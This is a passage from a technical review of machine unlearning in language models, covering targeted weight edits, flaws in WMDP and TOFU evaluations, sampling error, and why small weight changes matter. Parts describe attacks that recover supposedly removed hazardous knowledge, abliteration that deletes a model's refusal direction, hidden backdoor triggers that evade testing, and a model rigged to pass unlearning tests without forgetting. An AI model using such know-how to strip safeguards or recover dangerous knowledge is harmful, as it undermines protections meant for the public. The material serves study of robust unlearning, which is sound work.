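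Running programs at every training step is slow, so a developer would like a faster signal of when to stop. In 20 runs, Proud and Fram found that the natural candidate, the probability that the model gives to the tokens of known correct programs, was a poor guide. At the same threshold, the NPO models still had most of their Perl skill, while the RepNoise models had lost most of theirs. With RMU on all layers and a slightly different threshold, runs crossed the threshold anywhere from step 235 to step 333. The share of lost skill then rose by 13 to 45 percentage points between one check and the next, 11 to 15 steps later.

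Two features of the measure probably explain the mismatch. It scores only one particular solution, and a model can become less likely to write that solution while still knowing several others, which would make the loss of skill look worse than it is. The measure also scores each token given the correct program up to that point. A model writing its own code has to continue from its own mistakes, so its programs can stop working while the score still looks good.

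### Editing fewer layers

Proud and Fram then varied which layers RMU could change. They compared layer 6 alone, three spaced layers, three random layers, 9 layers, 18 layers, and all 36, running each setup five times. A run counted as a clean stop if at least one saved checkpoint had lost at least 56% of the original Perl skill, stayed within the limits on Python, Bash and ordinary text, and still wrote complete programs. The last condition was included because a model that stops partway through a program has lost more than its Perl skill.

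The single-layer edit stopped cleanly in 5 of 5 runs, and the wider edits in 0 to 2 of 5. In pilot runs, the model edited only at layer 6 declined gradually, and its failed programs were still recognisable as Perl. Edits to three spaced layers or to all 36 led straight to truncated or empty replies. The contrast was weaker for facts about film directors, where the single-layer edit again stopped cleanly in every run, but each wider edit also did so in at least 2 of 5.

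The experiment does not establish that narrow edits are more selective, because it cannot separate the number of layers from their position. Adding layers also changed which parts of the model the training adjusted and how strong the edit was overall. Position clearly matters, since an edit to layers 4, 7 and 11 in the pilot produced no progressive decline in Perl. Proud and Fram also picked layer 6 with hindsight and chose the Perl stopping points after training had finished.

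Even a clean stop was only a modest achievement. A model that has lost 56% of its original skill still solves about 41% of the problems, and someone who wants a working program can ask again if an attempt fails. All five of these models regained at least half of the lost performance after fine-tuning on only 8 examples.

To test whether a developer could stop in time without hindsight, Proud and Fram fixed the stopping rule in advance and ran the all-layer edit on five new seeds. In three of the five runs, damage to Bash exceeded its limit before Perl reached the target. They then made Bash half of the programming material in the retain set, and the same happened in all five further runs. This suggests that including a skill in the retain set is not enough to protect it. It does not show that the extra Bash did harm, because the two groups of runs were not matched.

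### Locating the knowledge first

If a developer could find the weights that hold a model's dangerous knowledge, editing only those weights might leave its other skills intact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) propose using research on how models work internally to guide these edits. They expect the best target to be the layers that look up a fact, not the later ones that turn it into an answer, because attackers could find another way to extract a fact the model still looks up. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) offers some support for targeted edits. It reports that standard unlearning barely changes the vectors of weights that encode a concept, and that deleting those vectors directly does remove the knowledge.

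Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts with separate jobs. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece *UcVc*ᵀ measures how strongly the incoming activations point along the direction *Vc*, and adds the direction *Uc* to the output in proportion. The remainder Δ is what the pieces don't cover. The method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), trains a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each input, and favours decompositions in which few of them do. An automated search then tests the estimate by switching off supposedly irrelevant pieces in the combination that most disturbs the output. Braun and colleagues decomposed a model with 67 million weights and used the pieces to change by hand how it predicts emoticons. Proud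 and Fram tried to delete facts from the same model. They added a training objective that favours pieces whose removal suppresses one fact and nothing else, and tested it on 34 facts with six settings. None of the settings worked, even on the facts used in training. Weak edits left the facts in place, stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or predictions on ordinary text, and different facts were sometimes matched to identical pieces.

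Decomposing a whole model is expensive, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts that handle chosen inputs. Their method, tPD, leaves everything else in a remainder and also trains on ordinary text to minimise how much the pieces interfere with other inputs. In a 12-layer model, they erased a short, memorised phrase, the completion of the Python line "import numpy as" with "np", and the model's predictions on other text hardly changed. When they targeted all code in the web styling language CSS, they found 1,638 pieces but could not delete them all, because many were also active on other text. They also warn that a model may store the same knowledge twice, and that the second copy can stay hidden in the remainder. Proud and Fram applied tPD to film-director facts in Qwen3-1.7B, where only ten layers were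 decomposed well enough to use. Deleting the pieces they located lowered accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it damaged other film facts. Ordinary RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, though they did not check the side effects at that depth.

Feature-guided editing starts from units inside a layer, each of which adds a vector to the output when active. One vector often mixes several concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents PISCES, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite such vectors as combinations of simpler features. PISCES finds features that favour words related to the target, such as names from Harry Potter, and gives them negative values in the units where they are strongest. Across eleven concepts in the model Gemma-2-2b-it, accuracy on the erased concept fell to 14.3%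 of its original level, while accuracy on similar topics stayed at 84.1%. The figures for RMU were 21.8% and 77.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were nearly equal, at 7.7% and 87.6% for PISCES and 8.3% and 86.7% for RMU. PISCES needs clean features, and it did worse on concepts that lacked them, such as uranium.

Proud and Fram's test of PISCES shows why such experiments need random-site controls, in which researchers make the same kind of edit at randomly chosen places. They erased knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma-2-2b-it, then attacked the edited models to try to recover it. Most of the comparable RMU models recovered the knowledge, but the PISCES models did not. Several models with edits to random features also resisted recovery, even though those edits had removed less knowledge, so the resistance might come from the editing operation itself rather than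 from localisation. Proud and Fram call the result inconclusive because some controls were missing and the rest did not match the PISCES edits in overall damage.

Embedding resets change the embedding table, where words enter the model. The table holds one row of weights for each token, so a token that stands for a single person or place has its own row. Proud and Fram reset 140 such rows in a retrained version of the 67-million-weight model, and recall of the related facts dropped to 0.06. Replacing them with rows adapted from a similar model brought recall back to 0.82. Deeper layers may still have held the facts, but the new rows also carry facts themselves, since they raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a reference model whose training text had left out those people and places. The approach would be hard to use elsewhere, since only 1 of 307 tokens checked in Qwen3 was suitable.

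### Whether the location matters at all

These attempts may all have failed because the methods targeted the wrong part of the model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed that uncertainty by deciding in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on TOFU's retain set, then taught them the forget set while allowing changes to only 10% of the units' output vectors. They then unlearned the forget set by editing either those same vectors or an equally large random selection of the others.

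Lee and colleagues found that editing the right place made no significant difference to the trade-off between forgetting and retention with any of four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU (every p-value was above 0.3). With five seeds per comparison, they could have missed a small benefit. They also tested three published localisation methods on ordinary TOFU models, and random selection did slightly better than all of them. Apparently a model can unlearn the same fact through changes in many places, much as it can fail to answer "Paris" because its handling of the word "capital" is damaged.

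A later experiment supports localisation more strongly. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) stored invented people's personal details in known individual weights and measured how accurately each method targeted those weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight shows more sign of the edit than a randomly chosen other weight, so blind editing scores 0.5. SimNPO scored 0.515, yet it suppressed email addresses almost as well as gradient difference confined to the correct weights. The confined edit did less damage to general ability, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further fine-tuning. For phone numbers and driving licences, the two methods were equally resistant to resurfacing.

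The two experiments are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured how much a model forgets for a given amount of damage, while Boglioni and colleagues saw their clearest gain in how well the forgetting lasts. Part of that gain may come from editing fewer weights, because Boglioni and colleagues' main comparison lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used, which restricted the same method to a random set of weights. In both experiments, the researchers had put the knowledge in one place themselves. Nothing forces a model that learned virology from millions of documents to store it in one place, so there may be no compact location to find.

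### Blocking the harmful part of each update

Selectivity does not have to depend on a map of the knowledge. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, instead check every weight at every training step. Most methods damage the retained skills and then train on the retain set to repair them. Sondej and colleagues argue that repair is expensive and incomplete, since the original training put enormous effort into finding good values for the weights. Their rule, disruption masking, compares two gradients for each weight *i*:

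$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_i^{\text{forget}} & \text{if } g_i^{\text{forget}} \text{ and } g_i^{\text{retain}} \text{ have the same sign}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method applies a mask so that a weight changes only if the change that lowers the forget loss does not raise the retain loss. Suppose that three weights have forget gradients of 2, −1 and 3 and retain gradients of 0.5, 1 and −2, and that each weight moves by 0.01 times its forget gradient in the direction that lowers the forget loss. Without the mask, the forget loss falls by about 0.14 and the retain loss rises by about 0.06. With the mask, only the first weight moves, so the forget loss falls by about 0.04 and the retain loss falls by about 0.01. Each step forgets less, but the method can take many more steps before it reaches the limit on damage to other skills. The method uses a running average of the retain gradients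 so that the mask does not depend on one small sample of text.

Sondej and colleagues tested the rule on models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights. The tasks included removing Python while raising the error on Wikipedia text by no more than 0.05, and removing hazardous biology while losing at most one percentage point on MMLU. They then fine-tuned each model to bring the skill back and measured how much of the forgetting survived. Within these limits on damage, disruption masking accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over an earlier method, TAR. The best weights to change were in the matrices through which units receive their input. Changing the matrices through which units send their output did a lot of general damage and caused little forgetting.

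This is good evidence that more careful updates produce more forgetting for the same general damage. It is much weaker evidence about closely related skills, which were the ones damaged in the Perl experiment. The Python task did not test other programming languages, and the MMLU score left out all questions on biology and health, so a model could have lost harmless biology knowledge without its score dropping. The mask protects only what the retain set represents. In a discussion below the progress report, one of the researchers called the drop in WMDP accuracy "underwhelming" and attributed it mainly to selectivity that was still too low and to little overlap between the forget texts and the test. The researcher added that a newer version had lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with very little damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. Proud and Fram did not include disruption masking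 in their experiments, so it remains open whether it could remove Perl without damaging Bash.

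## What tests of unlearning measure and what they miss

Most developers check an unlearning edit in three steps, which Li and colleagues set out when they introduced WMDP. The tester first gives the model four-option questions on the topic it should have forgotten, and counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D gets the highest raw score as its answer. Next, the tester measures general ability with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and written conversations from MT-Bench. Finally, the tester compares both results with the original model's. A successful edit lowers the score on the forgotten topic to about 25%, the level of blind guessing, and leaves the other scores almost unchanged.

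Comparison with a retrained model would be better evidence, but it is usually too expensive. Evaluations therefore rely on substitutes that, according to Shankar and colleagues, do not verify that the information has left the model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used some version of the forget-and-retain check. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the papers.

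Overall benchmark scores can miss large losses in individual subjects. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one percentage point, but its score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its computer security score dropped from 65% to 45%.

The problems below arise even when nobody changes the weights after unlearning. Tests that fine-tune the model, or that compare its weights directly with a reference model's, are a separate matter.

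### Question format

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both copies refused all 159 test questions, so they would have scored zero on a test that counted correct answers. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose candidates such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each candidate and picked the one for which "Yes" was most probable relative to "No". When the true answer was among the candidates, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

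Over all 159 facts, including those for which the small model never proposed the right answer, the method was correct 83.7% of the time. Taking the small model's most common suggestion was correct 85.2% of the time, so the method would not have been a useful way to extract the answers. Proud and Fram had also examined some of the facts while planning the experiment. The result does show that a model can refuse every question on a topic and still recognise the answers nearly as well as before.

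Those two models had learned to refuse, so it is not very surprising that their knowledge survived. The RMU edits to geography facts are a fairer test of unlearning, and ranking candidates by the probability of "Yes" still found every true answer after the deepest edits. Proud and Fram tried 24 RMU configurations, at three depths in two Qwen models. All of them exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities, so a developer would have had to reject them. If anything, this makes the result worse for RMU, because edits strong enough to do unacceptable damage still left the facts recognisable.

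Multiple-choice tests can also hide that a model has broken down. Fan, Wang and colleagues gave one WMDP question to two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU. The original model chose the correct answer, B, but both unlearned versions chose D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO version repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU version produced a sentence with no clear meaning. NPO had lowered the raw scores of all four letters to similar values, so that version's wrong choice reflected a general collapse more than the loss of one fact.

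A separate language model judged whether each written reply implied the correct answer. It found that 70% of the original model's replies did, compared with 38% after unlearning with ELM, 16% with RMU and 2% with NPO. Two other judges ranked the methods in the same order. But gibberish gets the same mark as a coherent reply that lacks the correct answer, so NPO's 2% is not good evidence of selective forgetting. The NPO model also did much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving math word problems. Written answers are informative only if the tester also collects them on topics the model was meant to retain.

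The result of an unlearning test can depend on how the model's answer is read. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used an automated search to find a string of text that brings back forgotten answers when placed before a question. With the string in place, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but 26.3%, close to chance, when they had the model write its answer. Testers using these two methods would reach opposite conclusions about whether the knowledge had survived. Neither score settles the question, because a model may recognise an answer that it cannot produce. It is safer for a developer worried about misuse to report the highest score across several formats.

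### Changes outside the tested topic

A forget score covers only the questions in the test. Somebody could change how the model behaves elsewhere without moving the score at all.

Refusal is the clearest example of what these tests miss. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it answered multiple-choice WMDP questions. The probability it assigned to the correct letter hardly changed. But the same intervention made the model less likely to refuse open-ended versions of questions that it usually refused. Comparing WMDP scores from before and after would therefore not have revealed that the model had lost a safeguard.

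The scoring procedure helps to explain this. Llama mostly refused certain questions when they were open-ended. When it saw the same questions with four answer options, the probability that its reply would begin like a refusal was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut that probability to about 0.05. Testers normally include this instruction because it makes answers easy to score, but it also suppresses refusals, so a test that includes it can miss them.

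A hidden trigger, a phrase that somebody has trained the model to react to, is even harder to find by testing. For example, the model might answer dangerous questions only when the phrase appears. If the trigger can be any sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10¹⁸ possibilities. A few thousand fixed questions will almost certainly not contain the right one, so the model will score the same as a clean model unless the trigger also affects other prompts.

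A test can also miss an edit because it has no questions on the subject that was edited. The RMU edit that halved Zephyr-7B's biology score left its chemistry score unchanged at 45.8%. Similarly, later training the model on chemical weapons might not change its biology score. Testing more subjects reduces the problem, but only for subjects the tester thinks to include.

### Whether benchmark scores measure progress

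Thaker and colleagues argue that benchmarks of this kind are weak measures of progress and can be misleading. One objection is that the forget and retain questions rarely overlap, whereas real requests often mix harmful and harmless subjects. They took the harmless MMLU questions and replaced a random wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The swap should not make a question harder, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better after it, but the RMU version lost about 28 percentage points and ended up close to random guessing. Presumably the term alone triggered the scrambling that RMU had trained into the model.

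Thaker and colleagues found a similar failure on TOFU by putting two questions into one prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden prompts and then corrupts them, answered both correctly in the paper's printed example, so it revealed information about the author it was supposed to forget. More often, ECO and the refusal-trained model treated the whole prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent, which looks weak on the standard test, gave answers of much the same quality whether the questions were asked together or separately.

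Another objection is that researchers can fit their methods to the test. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of an author the model is meant to forget, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds one. The filter scored between 99.7% and 100% on forgetting and 100% on retention without changing the model.

The classifier in the original version of ECO had a less obvious shortcut. The testing software begins every question with a line naming its subject. The retain questions came from subjects such as "college biology", while the opening lines of the hazardous questions did not contain the word "college", and the classifier had learned to rely on this difference. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the opening line, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

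Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, had warned that testing on it alone could create "a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues mainly criticize how others use the benchmark scores. They recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and a hidden set of questions, and that researchers state what kind of attacker a method should withstand. They would also reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training texts, which would exclude most work on WMDP, and call the suppression of a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment".

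Feng and colleagues, who cite this critique, agree that scores depend too much on format. They add that tougher tests can make unlearning look worse than it is, because the test may supply the missing information. In their example, a 100-token string found by search, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of the biology questions takes about 1,400 bits, so in principle the string could contain those answers.

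That calculation shows only that there is room for the answers. The search normally uses fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it would find the answers to more than a thousand others. Feng and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised it, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string. When they put the string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not had the extra training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the gain may come from better use of what the model already knew, but a higher score after such an attack does not prove that unlearning failed. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers state how much information an attack could add, and report results across formats.

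The two critiques are compatible. A low score on the standard check is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge, and a high score after a heavily optimised attack is weaker evidence than it seems that the model still had the knowledge before the attack.

### Sampling error

Small changes in a score may also be due to chance. Suppose an unlearned model answers 26% of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly, which is 331 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all those the testers could have asked. The standard error, which measures how far the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is

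$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{1273}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions.

Now suppose that somebody edits the model and it gets 20 more questions right. The score rises to 351 out of 1,273, or 27.6%. The difference is 1.6 points, but both scores have an error, and for two independent scores the errors combine:

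$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{before}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{after}}^2} \approx 0.018$$

Chance could easily produce a rise of 1.6 points when the standard error is 1.8. By Miller's formula for planning a test, the true change would have to be about 5 points, or 62 questions, for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The drops in the original WMDP results are far larger than this, but a tester might dismiss a partial return of the knowledge as chance.

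Comparing the two versions question by question works better. Some questions are harder than others for both versions, and subtracting one result from the other on each question removes that shared variation. If *g* questions change from wrong to right and *l* change from right to wrong, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(g+l) - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

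Only the questions whose result changed contribute to it. The same net gain of 20 can therefore be clear or doubtful:

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | 95% range for the true change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 1.8 | −1.9 to 5.0 |
| Same questions, 70 gained and 50 lost | 0.9 | −0.1 to 3.3 |
| Same questions, 40 gained and 20 lost | 0.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Same questions, 20 gained and none lost | 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.3 |

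Pairing results by question helps most when an edit leaves most answers unchanged, as a small edit probably does. If the model made a new random guess each time, its results on a question before and after the edit would be unrelated, and pairing would not help.

Written answers add another source of error, because the model may reply differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this error. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments that combine pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller. For multiple choice, Miller recommends recording the probability of the correct letter instead of just right or wrong, which also picks up changes that right-or-wrong scoring misses. For example, if an edit raises the correct letter's probability from 0.10 to 0.24 while another letter stays on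 top at 0.26, the answer is scored as wrong both before and after the edit.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate. WMDP's biology questions draw on a collection of research papers, and results on questions from the same paper may well be correlated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 1.2 points were too small by that much, the true value would be between 2 and 3 points.

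### Certifying removal without a retrained model

Better formats, more topics and more questions would improve the usual check, but the tester would still have to decide what score counts as forgotten. A retrained model would provide that score. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) investigated how well a tester can judge forgetting without a retrained model.

In one study, researchers taught invented facts to nine small open models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, planning to make the models forget some of the facts later and keep the rest. For comparison, they trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They repeated this with different random seeds, for a total of 45 cases, and judged 820 unlearned models across them. Because they had the reference, they could check every proposed test against the right answer.

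A common research criterion accepts an unlearned model if its predictions match a reference model's on the wordings used in training. When Yang and Yeung reworded the facts meant to be forgotten, the models that passed had an error 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. The criterion had accepted models that no longer produced the trained wordings but kept much of the knowledge behind them.

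Yang and Yeung's own first certificate also failed. It set fixed limits on damage to the retained facts and on recovery of the forgotten facts after relearning, and it required a pass on reworded questions. The retrained reference, which is correct by definition, met all the conditions in only 1 of 45 cases. The limits were too strict, since even the model that had learned every fact and forgotten none exceeded the limit on damage to retained facts in 41 cases.

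The test on reworded questions was the part that worked. For each unlearned model, it measures how much the error on the facts the model was meant to forget has changed since before the model learned them, and compares this with the change on similar facts the model never learned. If the error on the facts it was meant to forget is still unusually low, the model has kept some knowledge of them. On wordings reserved for a final trial, the model that had forgotten nothing failed the test in all 45 cases, and the reference passed in 44.

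A rank test that compares forgotten facts with other facts can detect remaining knowledge only if it has enough comparison facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to split the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Testing 20 models at once requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the test could not have rejected any model, however much knowledge the model retained. A tester who did not know this could easily have mistaken that result for successful unlearning. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 possible splits, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

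A model can pass these tests without having forgotten the facts. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned them. Yang and Yeung also built models meant to pass without forgetting. In one, they subtracted 10 from the raw score of every token in the answers it was supposed to forget, which cuts the odds of each token by a factor of about 22,000 but removes nothing from the weights. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test based only on its output, including a comparison with the reference. They therefore offer their tests as a way to catch developers' honest mistakes, not deliberate attempts to fool the tester.

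A revised certificate based its limits on the retrained reference model's results and how much those results varied between retraining runs. In a typical model family, retraining on identical data shifted the error on a tenth of the facts by at least 0.93 nats, so even the ideal comparison is somewhat imprecise. The revised certificate approved 38 models across 15 of the 45 cases and was inconclusive in the other 30. Most of the approvals came from the family with the noisiest retraining, and applying the strictest family's tolerance throughout left only four approvals. Setting the limits also required the retrained reference, which a developer of a large model does not have.

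Yang and Yeung prove that choosing better limits would not help for some facts. Their proof compares two situations in which a tester gets the same measurements, both from the unlearned models and from never-learned facts. The retained texts imply the forgotten fact in only one of these situations, so a retrained model could still work it out there. Any rule based on those measurements must give the same verdict in both situations, even though the correct amount of forgetting differs. The proof relies on strong assumptions, and it does not cover testers who can examine a model's internals or who know how the developer produced it.

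Answers in TOFU follow patterns that a model can partly infer from the retained authors, so the official retrained model has an error of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten authors, compared with about 8 on entirely new questions. When the test used the new questions as its baseline, every unlearned model seemed to retain too much, and the test rejected all 16 in each of three runs. Hazardous biology probably has the same problem on a larger scale, since a model can infer part of it from ordinary textbooks. The study used small models and a handful of invented facts per case, so it does not estimate how much of that knowledge a retrained model would still have.

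## Why small weight changes can alter behaviour or vanish in rounding

The tests described so far examine a model whose weights are as the developer left them. The size of a change to those weights is a poor predictor of its effect. Some edits that are tiny by any overall measure reverse a model's behaviour, while others disappear when someone saves the model in a less precise number format.

### Direction and size

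Take one output of a model, such as the raw score it gives to one answer, and call it *f*(θ). If an edit adds a small amount δ*ᵢ* to each weight, the output changes by roughly the gradient times the weight change:

$$f(\theta + \delta) \approx f(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient for weight *i*, which measures how fast the output rises as that weight increases. Suppose 10,000 weights each have a gradient of 1. Raising every weight by 0.001 raises the output by 10. An equally large edit that moves each weight up or down by 0.001 at random typically changes the output by only about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel.

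The gap widens as the number of weights grows. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, work out the worst case for an unlearned model. They measure an edit's total size ρ as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Among all small edits of that size, the one that follows the gradient undoes the most unlearning:

$$\delta^{*} = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad \text{which changes the loss by about } \rho\,\lVert g\rVert$$

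An edit in the best direction is typically more effective than a random edit of the same size by a factor of the square root of the number of weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that factor is about 90,000. Fine-tuning uses the gradient at every step, so a short run can change a chosen behaviour while barely moving the weights.

A small change in a score can also change an answer abruptly. Suppose a model gives "Ottawa" a score of 10.02 and "Toronto" a score of 10.00, and always picks the higher one. An edit that raises Toronto's score by 0.03 lowers Ottawa's share of their combined probability only from 50.5% to 49.75%, but the model now answers "Toronto". In a longer reply, the model continues from the new word, so the rest of the text may change too. If Ottawa had led by 5 points, the same edit would not have changed the answer.

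### Deleting one direction from a matrix

An edit can also remove something completely while leaving most of a matrix as it was. Let *W* be a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and let *r* be a column of 4,096 numbers with length 1, which represents one direction in the layer's output. The following edit deletes that direction:

$$W' = W - r\,(r^{\top} W)$$

For any input *a*, the part of the new output that lies along *r* is

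$$r^{\top}W'a = r^{\top}Wa - (r^{\top}r)(r^{\top}Wa) = 0$$

because *r*ᵀ*r* = 1. The layer can no longer write anything in that direction, whatever the input.

If no output direction of *W* is stronger than another, each of the 4,096 perpendicular directions accounts for 1/4096 of the sum of the squared entries. The size of a matrix is the square root of that sum, so this edit is 1/64 the size of *W*, or about 1.6%. A typical entry of 0.02 would change by about 0.0003. The edit removes the output along *r* entirely, whereas a random edit of the same size would change it by only about 1.6%.

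The effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use the deleted direction. If refusal depends on it, the model may stop refusing. Proud and Fram used this kind of deletion in their abliteration attacks, removing one or three directions from many matrices at once. Their targets included five versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to refuse questions about film directors and then protected with a defence meant to mislead such attacks. These versions each refused at least 98.6% of the test questions before the attack and at most 3.1% afterwards. Real matrices are not spread evenly across directions, so the size of such an edit can be above or below 1.6% per direction.

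### Why these edits are often close to low-rank

A low-rank edit changes a weight matrix along only a few directions. The deletion above has rank one, because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It alters nearly 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it.

Ordinary training tends to produce changes of this kind. For a layer with output *Wa*, the gradient from one token is the product *e a*ᵀ, where *a* is the incoming activation and *e* records how the loss depends on each part of the output. Training adds up such products over many tokens. If *e* points roughly the same way for all of them, the sum is close to one column times one row:

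$$\sum_t e_t\,a_t^{\top} \approx e\,\Big(\sum_t a_t\Big)^{\top}$$

RMU fits this description well, since it pushes the activations of every forget token towards the same fixed vector. Adaptive RMU changes only that vector's length, so it fits too. In the earlier example of RMU with two-dimensional inputs, the matrix that training approached differs from the starting matrix by a rank-one edit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\ 4 & -1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 4 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

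Most changes to a 2 × 2 matrix need two such products.

Safety training probably works in a similar way. Refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, so training a model to refuse many different requests should push the activations for all of them in much the same direction. This is only a tendency, because the retain loss adds its own corrections and common optimizers rescale the step for each weight separately, which spreads the change over more directions. Methods that act on the probabilities of many different words, such as NPO, are also less likely than RMU to produce one dominant direction.

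Unlearning can at least work with low-rank changes. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, froze the weights of Llama-2-7B and trained only an added product of two thin matrices, known as a LoRA adapter:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

The rank *k*, the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, was between 16 and 128, and α scales the edit. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, this means training 0.8% to 6% as many numbers as the matrix contains. One test measured how closely the model could continue passages from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. With NPO and a retain loss, ordinary unlearning lowered the score from 99.7 to 54.6, while the low-rank version lowered it to 22.7 and preserved other knowledge about equally well. However, the low-rank model answered questions about the books slightly better, so it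 had forgotten slightly less by that measure.

An edit that acts along a few directions is easier to reverse, as shown by blocking two directions in an RMU model. It is also easier to find with tamper detectors that compare weights.

### What sharpness adds

The gradient approximation can make an unlearned model look safer than it is. Training tends to stop where the forget loss has levelled off, so the gradient is close to zero and the approximation predicts that a small edit will do almost nothing. The edit's actual effect then depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards. An edit of size *s* raises the forget loss by about ½*hs*². This is the same formula as for damage to retained skills, except that *h* now measures the curvature of the forget loss.

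If *h* is 2, an edit of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If *h* is 200, the same edit raises it by 1. Researchers call the first model's loss flat and the second's sharp. Both models may score the same on every test of unlearning, because those tests measure the loss at a single set of weights. The curvature can also differ between directions. A loss that is flat in nearly all directions would change little under random edits, but an attacker who follows the gradient would tend to find the few sharp ones.

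Sharpness-aware unlearning trains against the worst small edit to the weights, of size at most ρ. Fan and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty of ρ times the length of the gradient, which favours flatter solutions. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the training algorithm affects robustness even when the loss formula stays the same. Besides Adam, a standard algorithm, they tried one that nudges all the weights in random directions and measures how the loss changes, without calculating a gradient. This effectively averages the loss over nearby sets of weights.

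The models they unlearned in this way forgot less at first and lost more of their other abilities, but later edits restored less of the forgotten knowledge. Lang and colleagues also mixed the weights of pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of two gradient-based models performed steadily at every proportion, but mixtures of an Adam model with a random-nudge model did not. They interpret this as a sign that random nudging leads to a separate region of solutions. The mixing test does not measure flatness directly, so flatness remains a plausible explanation of the extra robustness.

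### Rounding to 16 bits

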